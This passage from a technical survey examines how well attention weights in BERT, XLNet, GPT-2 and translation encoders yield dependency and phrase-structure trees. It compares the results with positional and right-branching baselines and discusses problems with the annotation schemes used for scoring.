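| Swedish | 39 | 51 | +12 | 74 |
| English | 36 | 47 | +11 | 71 |
| Spanish | 40 | 50 | +10 | 77 |
| Korean | 55 | 64 | +9 | 64 |
| Portuguese | 41 | 50 | +9 | 76 |
| Russian | 42 | 51 | +9 | 75 |
| Polish | 45 | 52 | +7 | 75 |
| Finnish | 42 | 48 | +6 | 66 |
| Arabic | 50 | 53 | +3 | 76 |
| Indonesian | 47 | 50 | +3 | 75 |
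| Turkish | 52 | 55 | +3 | 55 |
| Hindi | 46 | 48 | +2 | 72 |
| Japanese | 43 | 45 | +2 | 42 |
| Chinese | 41 | 42 | +1 | 38 |
| French | 40 | 41 | +1 | 45 |
| Italian | 40 | 41 | +1 | 58 |

The gains of ten points or more are too large to be explained by chance, even after picking the best of 144 attention heads. The same attention head, the eighth in layer 10, is also the best in seven languages: Czech, German, Swedish, English, Russian, Polish and Finnish. That much agreement is very unlikely to be chance, even though the sentences are translations of each other.

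But in eight languages the gain is three points or less. The third attention head in layer 2 is the best in French, Hindi, Japanese and Chinese, and in all four it scores within two points of the baseline. This head may just link neighbouring words. If so, no single attention head in these languages gives a better tree than a rule about position.

Ravishankar and colleagues suggest that word order and function words explain why some languages score higher. Universal Dependencies links content words directly to each other. In languages that express grammar through word endings, such as Arabic, Czech, Korean and Turkish, fewer articles and prepositions stand between content words, so linked words are more often neighbours. The high baselines in Arabic, Korean and Turkish fit this explanation, but the Czech baseline doesn't, as they point out. The explanation also accounts for the baselines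 better than for what attention adds. Arabic and Czech both reach 53, but the gain over the baseline is 3 points in Arabic and 13 in Czech.

For Chinese and Japanese, they suspect the tokenizer. Multilingual BERT makes each Chinese character a separate token, including in Japanese text, so some of the attention may go to combining characters into words. They found no explanation for French and Italian. Word order and function words are unlikely causes, because Spanish and Portuguese are similar to them in both respects, have nearly the same baselines and gain 9 or 10 points.

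The scores for individual relations are better evidence that attention reflects more than word position. Always guessing the most common distance between a subject and its verb finds 39% of subject links in English but only 10% in Hindi, where the object usually comes between them. The ninth attention head in layer 3 finds 60% in English and 52% in Hindi, so it can't be relying on a fixed distance.

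### Training the model to parse

A poor tree could mean that the model has little syntax, or that it stores its syntax somewhere other than the attention weights. To find out which, Ravishankar and colleagues put a dependency parser on top of multilingual BERT and trained the whole network on treebank trees so that the model would learn syntax. The parser predicts governors from BERT's final vectors, and the training doesn't reward attention matrices for resembling trees. The researchers reasoned that if the trees were still missing from the attention weights after training, the model must be storing them elsewhere.

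The trees appeared in most languages. The best attention head's score rose from 47 to 71 in English and from 53 to 78 in Czech. Scores did not change in Korean and Turkish, and they fell below the baselines in Japanese and Chinese. Ravishankar and colleagues again blame tokenization for the results in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For Turkish and French, they can only suggest that the treebanks may be annotated differently from the others.

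They then repeated the training with most of BERT frozen, so that only one kind of parameter could change. The score of the best attention head, averaged over the 18 languages, was 49 before training. It rose to 55 when only the keys could change, 60 for the dense layers, 63 for the queries and 64 for the values. With nothing frozen, it was 66.

The result for the values surprised them, because a layer computes its attention weights from queries and keys alone. But the values change the vectors that the layer passes on, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from those vectors. With only the values free to change, in 15 of the 18 languages the best attention head was in the last layer, where the changes from all the lower layers have accumulated. The gap between queries and keys is harder to explain, since the formula multiplies them together.

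The parser was about equally accurate in every setting, even with all of BERT frozen, so clearer trees in the attention weights did not make the parser noticeably better at finding governors.

The scores after fine-tuning also have a serious limitation. Ravishankar and colleagues joined all 18 parallel treebanks, which have no separate training portion, trained on them for 20 passes and then extracted trees from the same sentences. They tested the parser's own predictions on other treebanks, but not the attention trees. The scores of 71 and 78 show that an attention head can hold most of a dependency tree, but the network may have partly memorized the answers, so it's unclear whether a head would do the same for a new sentence.

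The overlap makes the failures in Japanese and Chinese more informative. In these languages, no attention head produced a better tree than simply linking neighbouring words, even on sentences whose trees the network had seen 20 times.

### Combining attention heads

Limisiewicz and colleagues noticed that several attention heads often share the work on one relation. In English BERT, one attention head links adjectives to nouns up to two words away, and another links them over longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". A tree from either one would miss some of the adjectives. Their method builds a tree from small groups of attention heads:

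1. For each relation and each direction (dependent to governor, or governor to dependent), rank the 144 attention heads by how often their largest weight is on the correct word. Start a group with the best one. Go down the list and add an attention head if averaging it with the group raises the accuracy. Once the group has four members, a new one can only replace an old one.
2. Average the attention matrices in each group. This gives two matrices per relation, one for each direction.
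3. Combine the two into one score for each possible link.
4. Merge the relations by keeping the highest score for each pair of words, and remember which relation it came from. This step is called max-pooling.
5. Find the maximum spanning tree with the gold root, and label each link with the remembered relation.

Step 3 uses a weighted geometric mean. If $D^r_{ij}$ is the average attention from dependent $i$ to governor $j$ in the groups for relation $r$, and $P^r_{ji}$ is the average attention from governor to dependent, the score is

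$$s_r(i,j) = \left(D^r_{ij}\right)^{\frac{a}{a+b}} \left(P^r_{ji}\right)^{\frac{b}{a+b}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the accuracies of the two groups. For determiners, these are about 0.97 and 0.69. With weights of 0.60 from "The" to "cat" and 0.20 in return, the link scores 0.38. If no other relation gives this pair a higher score, the link enters the final table as a determiner link.

The method covers twelve relations and leaves out clauses and punctuation. These are the results for English BERT on the parallel treebank. The labeled score counts a word as correct only if both its governor and its relation are right.

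| Method | Sentences used for selection | Attention heads used | UAS | Labeled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word baseline | none | none | 35.5 | |
| Best single attention head | the 1,000 test sentences | 1 | 37.2 | |
| One per relation and direction | 1,000 | 15 | 37.4 | 9.5 |
| One group of four per direction for all relations | 1,000 | 8 | 51.2 | |
| Up to four per relation and direction | 20 | 36 | 43.6 | 14.5 |
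| Up to four per relation and direction | 1,000 | 48 | 52.0 | 21.7 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from averaging. Choosing one specialist for each relation adds only 0.2 points to the score of the best single attention head, even though the specialist for determiners is right about 95% of them. That attention head also has a row for every verb and noun, and those rows have large entries too. Max-pooling lets these entries compete with the correct links, because the algorithm doesn't use the fact that "chased" is not a determiner. Averaging probably helps because a stray link has to be strong in several attention heads to stay strong in the average. The labels add very little. Eight attention heads chosen without regard to relation already reach 51.2, and in the full method fewer than half of the correct links have the correct label.

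### What the treebank contributes

The attention weights don't indicate which of the 144 attention heads to combine, so Limisiewicz and colleagues needed annotated sentences to choose them. Their trees therefore depend on those annotations as well as on attention.

The method uses little guidance, however. It makes at most 96 choices among 144 attention heads, which is less than 700 bits, or under 100 characters of text. That is far too little to store an English vocabulary or the grammatical patterns of individual verbs. Limisiewicz and colleagues contrast the method with trained probes, which have thousands of adjustable numbers. They also selected heads on different sentences from those they tested on, so their scores aren't inflated by picking heads that happened to do well on the test sentences, as scores in the single-head studies can be. For English, they selected heads using sentences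 from the European Parliament's proceedings, annotated by an automatic parser.

Selecting heads is also arguably fair, because the network can distinguish between them just as an analyst can. Each head's output reaches BERT's later layers through its own learned weights, so those layers can treat a head that specializes in objects differently from one that specializes in determiners.

Still, a few hundred bits can encode a useful preference for certain distances and directions. Four attention heads that point to the next word, the previous word and words slightly further away might together make a better tree than the next-word chain. A suitable control would run the same selection on an untrained BERT or on a set of fixed-distance rules, but Limisiewicz and colleagues compare their trees only with the two chains. For individual relations, they use the best fixed distance as a baseline, as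 the single-head studies do, which is fairer. This baseline averages 49.1% on the twelve relations, and the groups of attention heads average 73.4%. It is unknown how much of the 16.5-point gain for whole trees would remain over an equally flexible baseline.

Reducing the number of annotated sentences from 1,000 to 20 also lowers the UAS from 52.0 to 43.6, which halves the gain over the baseline. Clark and colleagues used more annotation, learning a weight for every attention head from a full treebank.

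With multilingual BERT, the same method scores 51.0 in English and 48.3 in French. The French score is 13.6 points above its baseline of 34.7, whereas a single attention head barely beat the baseline in French. Czech's lead over its baseline shrinks from 13 points to 6.1. Korean drops from 9 points above its baseline to 20.5 below, and Turkish also ends up below its baseline. The two studies use different scores and treat the root differently, but the changes are large enough to suggest that the extraction method strongly affects which languages seem to have syntax in their attention weights.

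Limisiewicz and colleagues point out that results are worst for Turkish, Korean and Japanese, the three languages that put the verb after the object. They suspect that multilingual BERT was trained on less text in these languages. A mismatch between treebanks may also have lowered the Korean score, because they selected attention heads on one Korean treebank and tested on another. Ravishankar and colleagues excluded Korean from a similar comparison because the annotation differed.

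### When the tree and the treebank disagree

All these scores assume that the treebank is right. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbed Masking*, give an example where this is debatable. They extracted trees from BERT by masking words, without using attention weights, and for "It closed on Sunday." their method made "on" the governor of "Sunday". Universal Dependencies has it the other way round:

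```
 Universal Dependencies          Extracted tree

        closed                       closed
       /   |   \                    /   |   \
     It  Sunday  .                It    on   .
           |                             |
           on                          Sunday
```

The extracted tree has the wrong governor for two of the five words, "on" and "Sunday", so its UAS is 60%. However, Wu and colleagues note that the tree matches another established annotation scheme.

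In *Function Words in Universal Dependencies* (2024), de Marneffe, Nivre and Zeman explain that the treebank's scheme represents every sentence as a tree over its words, so one word in a phrase like "from the room" has to govern the others. They choose the noun because it makes languages easier to compare. Finnish expresses "from the room" in a single word, *huoneesta*, and with nouns as governors the Finnish and English trees have the same core. They also regard the link between a noun and its preposition as different in kind from the one between a verb and its object. *The status of function words in dependency grammar*, a critique of the scheme, argues that linguistic evidence does not support placing function words under content words.

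This gives a strong case for accepting both trees. In *Neutralizing Linguistically Problematic Annotations in Unsupervised Dependency Parsing Evaluation*, Schwartz, Abend and colleagues (2011) measured how much such conventions affect parsers' scores. They tested three parsers that learn without treebank trees, changing at most 18 of each parser's several thousand parameters so that it followed the treebank's conventions in disputed structures such as prepositional phrases, "can eat", "to eat" and names like "John Doe". The scores rose by 9 to 15 points, although the parsers had learned nothing new about English. About 43% of the words in the *Wall Street Journal* treebank belong to at least one such structure. Even two sets of correct trees for the same sentences, converted from the Penn Treebank by different rules, agreed on only 85.6% of governors.

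Ignoring the direction of links solves only part of the problem. In the example, the link between "on" and "Sunday" now counts as correct, but the extracted tree links "closed" to "on" where the treebank links it to "Sunday", so its UUAS is 75%. Schwartz and colleagues proposed a more lenient measure, neutral edge direction, which accepts a word's governor if the treebank has it as that word's governor, dependent or governor's governor. By that measure the tree scores 100%, and the two sets of converted trees agree on 95.3%. However, the measure also accepts a tree that makes "big" the governor of "house", which hardly any linguist would defend, and it still penalizes some reasonable analyses of "John and Mary". Schwartz and colleagues therefore recommend reporting it alongside the ordinary score.

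Another response is to change the annotation used for scoring. Clark and colleagues did this on a small scale for possessives. One attention head pointed to the "'s" where the treebank has the noun before it, and they counted the "'s" as correct. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed three rules after looking at BERT's attention weights. They made "is" the root of "cat is an animal", treated "there" as the subject in "there is a spoon", and linked each item in a list to the previous item instead of the first. They used the altered annotation to measure accuracy on individual relations but scored whole trees against the original treebank, so the score of 52.0 does not depend on these changes.

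Changing the annotation to fit a model is risky because any systematic error can be reinterpreted as a different grammatical theory. If an attention head always attached objects to the nearest noun, one could write an annotation scheme in which that was correct. Limisiewicz and colleagues changed the annotation standard to fit BERT, but on the twelve relations their changes helped the positional baseline more. The accuracy of the attention heads rose only from 73.4% to 74.1%, while that of the best fixed distance rose from 49.1% to 52.8%. On relations between clauses, the accuracy of the attention heads fell from 41.0% to 38.3%. Reporting only the improvement on the twelve relations would have made the model look more syntactic, even though its lead over the baseline had shrunk from 24.3 to 21.3 percentage points.

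A safer test uses an alternative scheme that linguists designed for other reasons. Kulmizev, Ravishankar and colleagues (2020), in *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?*, compared Universal Dependencies with a variant in which prepositions and auxiliaries govern content words. They trained a probe to extract both kinds of tree from multilingual BERT's vectors in 13 languages. Universal Dependencies fitted better in most languages, by about three points on average in layer 7 and by more than ten in Italian and Japanese. The variant should have fitted better if BERT generally treated "on" as the governor of "Sunday". It tended to do so only in Basque, Turkish and, to a lesser extent, Finnish.

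This is evidence against attributing every reversed preposition to BERT's own grammar, but it doesn't settle the question for attention. The probe worked on vectors, and its preference may partly reflect the shape of the trees. The variant's trees are taller, and the original scheme had a larger advantage in languages where the height difference was larger (a correlation of 0.82). Fully trained parsers handled both schemes equally well. In the decoders that Sashida and colleagues studied, attention did fit the link from a preposition to the verb better than the link from the noun to the verb.

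Both schemes may omit some of what a model encodes. Chen and Chin (2026), in *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, used a probe to measure the distance between the subject and verb of an embedded clause in 13 language models. In Universal Dependencies, this distance was the same in all their test sentences. Compared with a baseline condition, the distance measured in every model was shorter when the clause had a finite verb and longer when it had an infinitive. Scores against a treebank that lacks this distinction can't show whether a model encodes it, whichever word governs the preposition.

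## Phrase trees from shared attention targets and from distances between neighbouring words

Phrase trees avoid the dispute over prepositions, because "on Sunday" is a phrase whichever of its two words governs the other. But they are harder to extract than dependency trees, because an attention weight connects two words, as a dependency link does, while a phrase can contain any number of words. Researchers therefore had to make assumptions about attention inside a phrase, such as that its words attend to the same position, or that neighbouring words in it have similar rows of weights.

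Mareček and Rosa (2018), in *Extracting Syntactic Trees from Transformer Encoder Self-Attentions*, made a first attempt with an English-to-German translation encoder. They averaged the attention heads in each layer, combined the layers into one matrix and scored every stretch of words by the attention among its words, divided by its length. Starting from the whole sentence, they split each stretch where the product of the two parts' scores was largest. For 42 Penn Treebank sentences, the trees often had the right clauses, noun phrases and short verb phrases, but the paper reports no evaluation scores.

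### Runs of words with one target

Mareček and Rosa (2019), in *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken*, followed this with a different method and a proper evaluation. They trained six models, each with 96 attention heads in its encoder, to translate between English, French and German. When plotted, the attention matrices of about two thirds of the heads had short vertical bars, where a run of neighbouring words all attended to one position. They called these bars balusters, after the posts of a staircase railing, and noticed that many covered a phrase, such as a noun with its article or a clause between two commas.

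To turn the runs into trees, they first hardened each matrix by keeping the largest weight in every row and setting the rest to zero. This loses little, because most attention heads put nearly all of a word's attention on one position anyway. Every run of words with the same remaining target is then a candidate phrase. Its weight is the average attention its words pay to the target, added up over all the attention heads that have the same run:

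$$w'_{a,b} = \sum_{h \in H_{a,b}} \frac{1}{b-a+1} \sum_{o=a}^{b} A^h_{o,\,i_h}$$

Here $H_{a,b}$ is the set of attention heads with a run from word $a$ to word $b$, $A^h$ is the hardened matrix of attention head $h$, and $i_h$ is the run's target in that matrix.

Short runs are much more common than long ones, so these weights favour short phrases. Mareček and Rosa corrected for this by dividing each weight by the average weight of candidates of the same length. In the usual example sentence, suppose the two-word candidates are "The cat" with a weight of 2.6, "a mouse" with 2.4 and "chased a" with 1.0. Their average is 2.0, so the equalised weights $w$ are 1.3, 1.2 and 0.5. If "chased a mouse" is the only three-word candidate, its equalised weight is 1, whatever its original weight.

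The last step is a search for the best binary tree with the CKY algorithm, named after John Cocke, Tadao Kasami and Daniel Younger. It computes a score for every stretch of words, starting with the shortest, and uses the scores of shorter stretches to compute those of longer ones. For each stretch it tries every split point $k$ and keeps the best:

$$s_{a,b} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\max_{a \le k < b}\left[(w_{a,k} + s_{a,k}) + (w_{k+1,b} + s_{k+1,b})\right]$$

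Single words have a score of 1. If they also have a weight of 1, and stretches that are not candidates have a weight of 0, these are the options for the whole sentence:

| Split | Scores of the two parts | Weights of the two parts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The / cat chased a mouse | 1.00, 1.01 | 1.0, 0 | 0.75 |
| The cat / chased a mouse | 1.00, 1.05 | 1.3, 1.0 | **1.09** |
| The cat chased / a mouse | 1.08, 1.00 | 0, 1.2 | 0.82 |
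| The cat chased a / mouse | 0.95, 1.00 | 0, 1.0 | 0.74 |

The algorithm has already found that the best split of "chased a mouse" is after "chased", so it produces the correct tree. Because it compares all the ways of dividing a sentence, a split that looks good on its own can't cause errors in the rest of the tree, as it could in the 2018 method.

An attention head that tracks dependencies can mislead this method. In the first example matrix above, every word except the root attends most to its governor. The only run of two or more words is "chased a", which is not a phrase, but both words attend most to "mouse". The method works best when a noun attends to the same position as its article, which doesn't happen in a head that links words to their governors.

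### Scores for the translation encoders

Mareček and Rosa extracted trees for 1,000 sentences from the European Parliament's proceedings. The table gives F1 scores. The balanced baseline divides every stretch of words near the middle. The last column shows the gain from using only selected attention heads.

| Encoder | Balanced baseline | Random-weight control | All attention heads | Gain from selection |
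|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 26.8 | 22.3 | 32.8 | +8.1 |
| English to French | 26.8 | 22.3 | 32.6 | +7.2 |
| German to English | 34.8 | 29.3 | 42.6 | +3.1 |
| German to French | 34.8 | 29.3 | 43.6 | +3.5 |
| French to English | 31.3 | 25.3 | 41.9 | +9.9 |
| French to German | 31.3 | 25.3 | 44.2 | +10.2 |

Mareček and Rosa call these results clearly positive, in contrast to those of Raganato and Tiedemann. The trees beat every baseline in every language, and the version that uses all attention heads does so without tuning. But the baselines are weak, at least for English. Mareček and Rosa did not test a right-branching baseline, although they observe that their English reference trees are strongly right-branching. On the Penn Treebank, right-branching trees score 39.4 and balanced trees 18.5. A right-branching baseline might still not have won, because they kept the punctuation,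 and a final full stop is enough to make most phrases in a right-branching tree wrong.

Punctuation may also have helped the attention trees. The longer runs often attend to a punctuation mark or a conjunction, so they could mark the edges of clauses without reflecting much grammar. A baseline that split sentences at commas would show how much this contributes. Word pieces may also have inflated the scores. The trees have word pieces as their leaves, and the reference trees treat a split word such as "vin-e-growers" as a phrase, so an encoder gets credit for keeping the pieces of a word together.

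The Stanford Parser, which was trained on treebanks, produced the reference trees automatically, so some are wrong. Under an unusual scoring rule, an extracted phrase counts as correct if it crosses no reference phrase, where two phrases cross if they overlap and neither contains the other. This is fair to binary trees, because it doesn't penalise the extra phrases they add inside a flat phrase such as "a small grey mouse". However, it makes high precision easier to achieve when the reference trees are flat, as the German and French ones are, which helps explain why even the baselines score higher in those languages. Recall is as strict as usual, because any reference phrase missing from a complete binary tree crosses at least one of the tree's phrases.

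Mareček and Rosa selected attention heads by starting with none, repeatedly adding the one that gave the highest precision, and keeping the best set they found. The sets contained 18 to 32 of the 96 heads. The researchers selected the heads on 100 sentences and scored them on the full 1,000, apparently including those 100, and they warn that the gains are probably somewhat inflated. On average, 36% of the selected heads were in the first layer, where most words attend to themselves or a near neighbour and the runs are short. Part of the gain may therefore come from grouping nearby words.

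### Syntactic distance

The second approach derives trees from distances between neighbouring words. *Neural Language Modeling by Jointly Learning Syntax and Lexicon* (Shen, Lin and colleagues, 2017) introduced syntactic distance as part of a recurrent language model. For every pair of adjacent words, the network computed a number that was meant to be small inside a phrase and large at its edges. These numbers determined which earlier words the network used to predict the next one. The network learned from text alone. On Penn Treebank sentences of up to ten words, its trees had an F1 of 70.0, compared with 61.7 for the right-branching baseline.

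Shen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *Straight to the Tree*, gave the formal definition. For each gap, take the smallest phrase that contains both neighbouring words, and let $h$ be the height of that phrase in the tree. In the correct tree for the example sentence, "The cat" and "a mouse" have a height of 1, "chased a mouse" has a height of 2 and the sentence has a height of 3. The four gaps therefore have heights of 1, 3, 2 and 1. Syntactic distances are any numbers $d$ that put the gaps in the same order:

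$$\operatorname{sign}(d_i - d_j) = \operatorname{sign}(h_i - h_j)$$

Only the order matters, so a model doesn't have to get the heights themselves right. To recover the tree, one splits the sentence at the largest distance and repeats this within each part. Here are some invented distances:

```
The   0.21   cat   0.58   chased   0.40   a   0.17   mouse
```

The largest distance, 0.58, separates "The cat" from "chased a mouse". Within the second part, 0.40 is larger than 0.17, so "chased" splits off from "a mouse". This gives [[The cat] [chased [a mouse]]], the correct tree. In the 2018 study, a network trained on treebank trees to predict such distances, along with phrase labels, reached an F1 of 91.8 on the Penn Treebank, so representing trees as distances does not prevent accurate parsing.

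A stretch of words becomes a phrase if every distance between neighbouring words inside it is smaller than the distances at its two ends. One large distance in the wrong place can therefore break up a long phrase. *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads* (2020) criticizes the procedure as greedy because it ignores other possible subtrees. Methods that score whole spans address this problem.

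### Comparing neighbouring rows

Kim and colleagues took the distances directly from attention weights, without training anything. In plots of attention matrices, they had noticed blocks of neighbouring words with similar rows, and these blocks often matched phrases. They therefore defined the syntactic distance between two adjacent words as the difference between their rows. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two rows, with entries $p_j$ and $q_j$, one measure they used is the Jensen-Shannon distance:

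$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j p_j \log\frac{p_j}{m_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j q_j \log\frac{q_j}{m_j}}, \qquad m_j = \frac{p_j+q_j}{2}$$

The other is the Hellinger distance:

$$\mathrm{HEL}(P,Q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_j \left(\sqrt{p_j}-\sqrt{q_j}\right)^2}$$

Both distances are zero for identical rows and largest for rows with no targets in common. Unlike the method based on runs, they use all the weights in a row, so two words can be close even if their largest weights are on different positions.

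The first example matrix also gives a poor tree with this method. Its Hellinger distances are 0.41, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.44, which produce [[[The cat] [chased a]] mouse], with an F1 of 50%. "Chased" and "a" are closest because both attend mostly to "mouse". An attention head can link nearly every word to its governor and still give a poor phrase tree, so a low score from this method doesn't mean that the attention weights lack grammatical information.

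### Results on the Penn Treebank

Kim and colleagues tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In each layer, they tried every attention head and the average of all the heads. The table shows F1 and the percentage of treebank phrases of each type that the trees contain.

| Trees | F1 | Subordinate clauses | Noun phrases | Verb phrases | Prepositional phrases | Adjective phrases | Adverb phrases |
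|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-branching baseline | 39.4 | 68 | 24 | 71 | 42 | 27 | 38 |
| Random-weight attention | 20.1 | 11 | 25 | 14 | 19 | 22 | 26 |
| BERT-base | 32.4 | 28 | 42 | 28 | 31 | 35 | 63 |
| GPT-2 medium | 39.4 | 41 | 51 | 21 | 67 | 33 | 44 |
| XLNet-base | 40.1 | 35 | 56 | 26 | 38 | 47 | 68 |
| Compound PCFG | 55.2 | 56 | 74 | 41 | 68 | 40 | 52 |

XLNet-base has the best attention trees, and their overall score is almost the same as that of the right-branching baseline. However, XLNet's trees contain only 26% of verb phrases, which group together most of a sentence, compared with 71% for the baseline. They contain 68% of adverb phrases, compared with 38% for the baseline. These differences are not visible in the overall scores, and they show that XLNet's attention is not just reproducing the right-branching pattern.

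Phrase length accounts for some of the difference. With random distances, a two-word phrase in the middle of a sentence has a one-in-three chance of appearing in the tree, because the distance between its words only has to be smaller than the distances on either side. A ten-word verb phrase at the end of a sentence has a one-in-ten chance, because the distance before it has to be larger than all nine distances inside it. But training also helps the short phrases more. Compared with random-weight attention, XLNet gains 42 points on adverb phrases and only 12 on verb phrases. Kim and colleagues found that words such as "ago", "too" and "far" have unusual attention patterns that make adverb and adjective phrases stand out, so some of this success may depend on a few words.

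Kim, Dyer and Rush (2019) developed the compound PCFG in *Compound Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars for Grammar Induction*. It is a grammar learned from unannotated text, in which a neural network adjusts the rule probabilities for each sentence. It does better than XLNet's attention on noun and verb phrases but worse on adjective and adverb phrases. Research on parsing without treebanks has continued with grammars of this kind. Yamaki, Mochihashi and colleagues (2026), in *Holographic Neural PCFG for Unsupervised Parsing*, use one to get the best reported results so far in six languages, and mention syntactic distance only as earlier work.

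GPT-2's results need extra caution because each of its words can attend only to itself and earlier words. Suppose an attention head spreads its weight evenly over all the positions available to it. The first word puts all its attention on itself, the second puts 1/2 on each of two positions, and so on. The Hellinger distance between word $i$ and the next word is then

$$\sqrt{1-\sqrt{\frac{i}{i+1}}}$$

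The distance is 0.54 for the first gap, 0.43 for the second and 0.37 for the third, and it keeps falling after that. Splitting at the largest distance each time produces exactly the right-branching tree, so a decoder could score 39.4 in English without knowing any grammar. The random-weight control can't detect this, because Kim and colleagues ran it only on XLNet, where words can attend in both directions. Testing on languages with reversed word order would detect such a bias more directly.

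GPT-2 medium's low recall for verb phrases shows that its Penn Treebank trees are not simply right-branching, but its trees for sentences from MNLI look closer to right-branching. Kim and colleagues used an automatic parser to produce the reference trees for MNLI. GPT-2 medium scored 49.1 on this data set and found 61% of verb phrases and 32% of noun phrases, while the right-branching baseline scored 51.9 and found 75% and 28%. XLNet-base scored only 39.0, so its tie with the baseline on the Penn Treebank doesn't carry over to these shorter sentences.

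### Adding a preference for right-branching trees

Kim and colleagues then deliberately made the trees lean to the right. In a sentence with $m$ gaps, they added a term to each distance that shrinks steadily from the first gap to the last:

$$\hat{d}_i = d_i + \lambda \cdot \bar{d} \cdot \left(1 - \frac{i-1}{m-1}\right)$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the average distance in the sentence, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1.5, controls the strength of the effect. The formula adds $1.5\bar{d}$ to the first gap and nothing to the last, so splits near the start of the sentence become more likely.

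With the invented distances of 0.21, 0.58, 0.40 and 0.17, the average is 0.34 and the new values are 0.72, 0.92, 0.57 and 0.17. The largest is still between "cat" and "chased", so the tree stays correct. The distances from the first example matrix, which differ less from each other, become 0.99, 0.81, 0.49 and 0.44. These values produce the right-branching tree, and F1 rises from 50% to 75%. The added term therefore preserves clear distinctions between distances and, where they are unclear, favours right-branching, which is a good guess for English.

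Adding the right-branching bias raised XLNet-base's score from 40.1 to 48.3 and BERT-base's from 32.4 to 42.3. In XLNet's trees, recall rose from 26% to 50% for verb phrases and from 35% to 62% for subordinate clauses, but fell from 56% to 53% for noun phrases. Kim and colleagues reason that a model that already represented English as right-branching would gain nothing from the bias. They conclude that the models don't properly capture this property, at least as far as their method can detect.

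The gain may have a simpler explanation. If the distances are noisy estimates of the true ones, adding any correct information about English will improve them, even if the model represents that information well. The result shows that differences between attention rows lack a strong lean to the right, but not that the model lacks one.

With the bias term, XLNet's attention trees score 48.3. A very large $\lambda$ would make every tree right-branching and give a score of 39.4, so attention adds about nine points to what the bias could achieve alone. This is better evidence of phrase structure in attention than the original tie. However, Kim and colleagues don't report the random-weight control with the term added. The advantage is also much smaller on MNLI, where the best attention trees, from GPT-2 medium, score 53.9 with the term, two points above the right-branching baseline.

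### What the annotated trees contribute

The method involves no training, but Kim and colleagues used treebank trees to choose the layer, attention head and distance measure for each model. They scored the options, which also included distances between the models' word vectors, on the 1,700 annotated sentences in the Penn Treebank's validation section. A model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads gives 348 combinations to score, 312 of them based on attention.

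Shi, Livescu and Gimpel (2020), in *On the Role of Supervision in Unsupervised Constituency Parsing*, examined how much such choices matter. They tested four parsers that learn from plain text but that developers often tune on the same validation trees. ON-LSTM, a recurrent language model that also yields syntactic distances, scored 39.0 when tuned without trees and 51.5 when tuned on 15. The other three gained between 0 and 2.5 points from tuning on all 1,700. For comparison, they trained an ordinary parser on the validation trees. It scored 55.5 with 55 trees and 81.2 with all 1,700. Extra training on artificial sentences and its own output raised the second score to 85.1.

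The trees that Kim and colleagues used for selection would therefore have been enough to train a parser about twice as accurate as the attention trees. This weakens the case for using the method to parse without annotation. It is less of a problem for studying what attention contains, because a choice among 348 options conveys less than nine bits of information, far less than Limisiewicz and colleagues' selection of attention heads. The choice can still favor an option that happens to be biased toward the correct trees. The comparison with random weights is also slightly uneven, because the control score is averaged over the distance measures while the trained model's score uses the better one, but this can't explain a difference of 20 points.

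Kim and colleagues replaced the fixed formulas with a trained one to estimate how good the distances could become. They kept XLNet-base frozen and trained a single linear layer on the Penn Treebank's training section to predict distances from the word vectors. The seventh layer gave the best F1, 65.1, and the first layer gave the worst, 58.0. The same procedure on an untrained XLNet scored 41.2, slightly more than the trained model's attention achieved with the fixed formulas. This illustrates how much a classifier can learn from the treebank itself.

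The experiment that scored 65.1 used only vectors, because rows of attention weights vary in length with the sentence, which makes them unsuitable as input to a linear layer. The score is thus not an upper limit for attention. It shows that XLNet represents more phrase structure than the simple distances recover, but not how much of that structure is in the attention weights.

### Single attention heads before and after fine-tuning

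Luo (2021), in *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, applied the method to each of the 144 attention heads in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, using the Jensen-Shannon distance and the right-leaning term with $\lambda = 1.5$. He then fine-tuned both models on four tasks. QQP and STS-B involve judging whether two sentences have similar meanings, QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and MNLI whether one sentence follows from another. These are the F1 scores of the best attention head in each model:

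| Model | Before fine-tuning | QQP | STS-B | QNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 39.47 | 39.97 | 39.48 | 39.74 | 39.66 |
| RoBERTa | 39.60 | 39.41 | 40.36 | 43.95 | 40.41 |

The right-branching baseline scores 39.46, so before fine-tuning the best attention heads beat it by 0.01 and 0.14 points. Luo concludes that no attention head has fully learned phrase structure. The scores are even weaker evidence than they seem, because the added term can produce them without any contribution from attention. In an attention head where each word attends only to the next one, neighbouring rows don't overlap, so all the distances are equally large. The added term alone then decides the order of the splits and produces the right-branching tree. BERT is known to have several attention heads close to this pattern, and Luo's best heads may be among them.

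Kim and colleagues averaged the attention heads in a layer and, with the same term, got 42.3 from BERT-base and 42.1 from RoBERTa-base. As with dependency trees, combining attention heads seems to recover more structure than choosing the best one.

The scores are more encouraging for some phrase types. The best BERT attention head for each type finds 46% of noun phrases, 57% of prepositional phrases and 65% of adverb phrases, compared with 25%, 42% and 38% for the baseline. These margins are too large to come from luck in picking the best of 144 heads. For verb phrases and subordinate clauses, no head in either model beats the baseline, even with the term that favors exactly these phrases.

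Fine-tuning changed most of the best scores by less than a point. The exception was RoBERTa fine-tuned on QNLI, which gained more than four points and found 53% of noun phrases instead of 48%. On average, attention heads in the upper layers improved after fine-tuning on the two inference tasks, QNLI and MNLI, and got worse after the two similarity tasks. Luo doesn't explain why, and two tasks of each kind are too few to show that the type of task is responsible.

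He also tested whether the models need the attention heads that yield the best trees. In each layer of the fine-tuned models, he ranked the heads by their F1 before fine-tuning and disabled some from the top or the bottom. BERT performed worse without the top ones. On QQP, its accuracy stayed above 80% without the bottom seven heads in every layer, over ten points higher than without the top seven. In RoBERTa, removing up to six heads per layer reduced performance on QQP more when they came from the bottom. Since a head that follows only word position can rank near the top, BERT's losses could also reflect a need for information about word order.

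## Phrase trees from scores for whole spans

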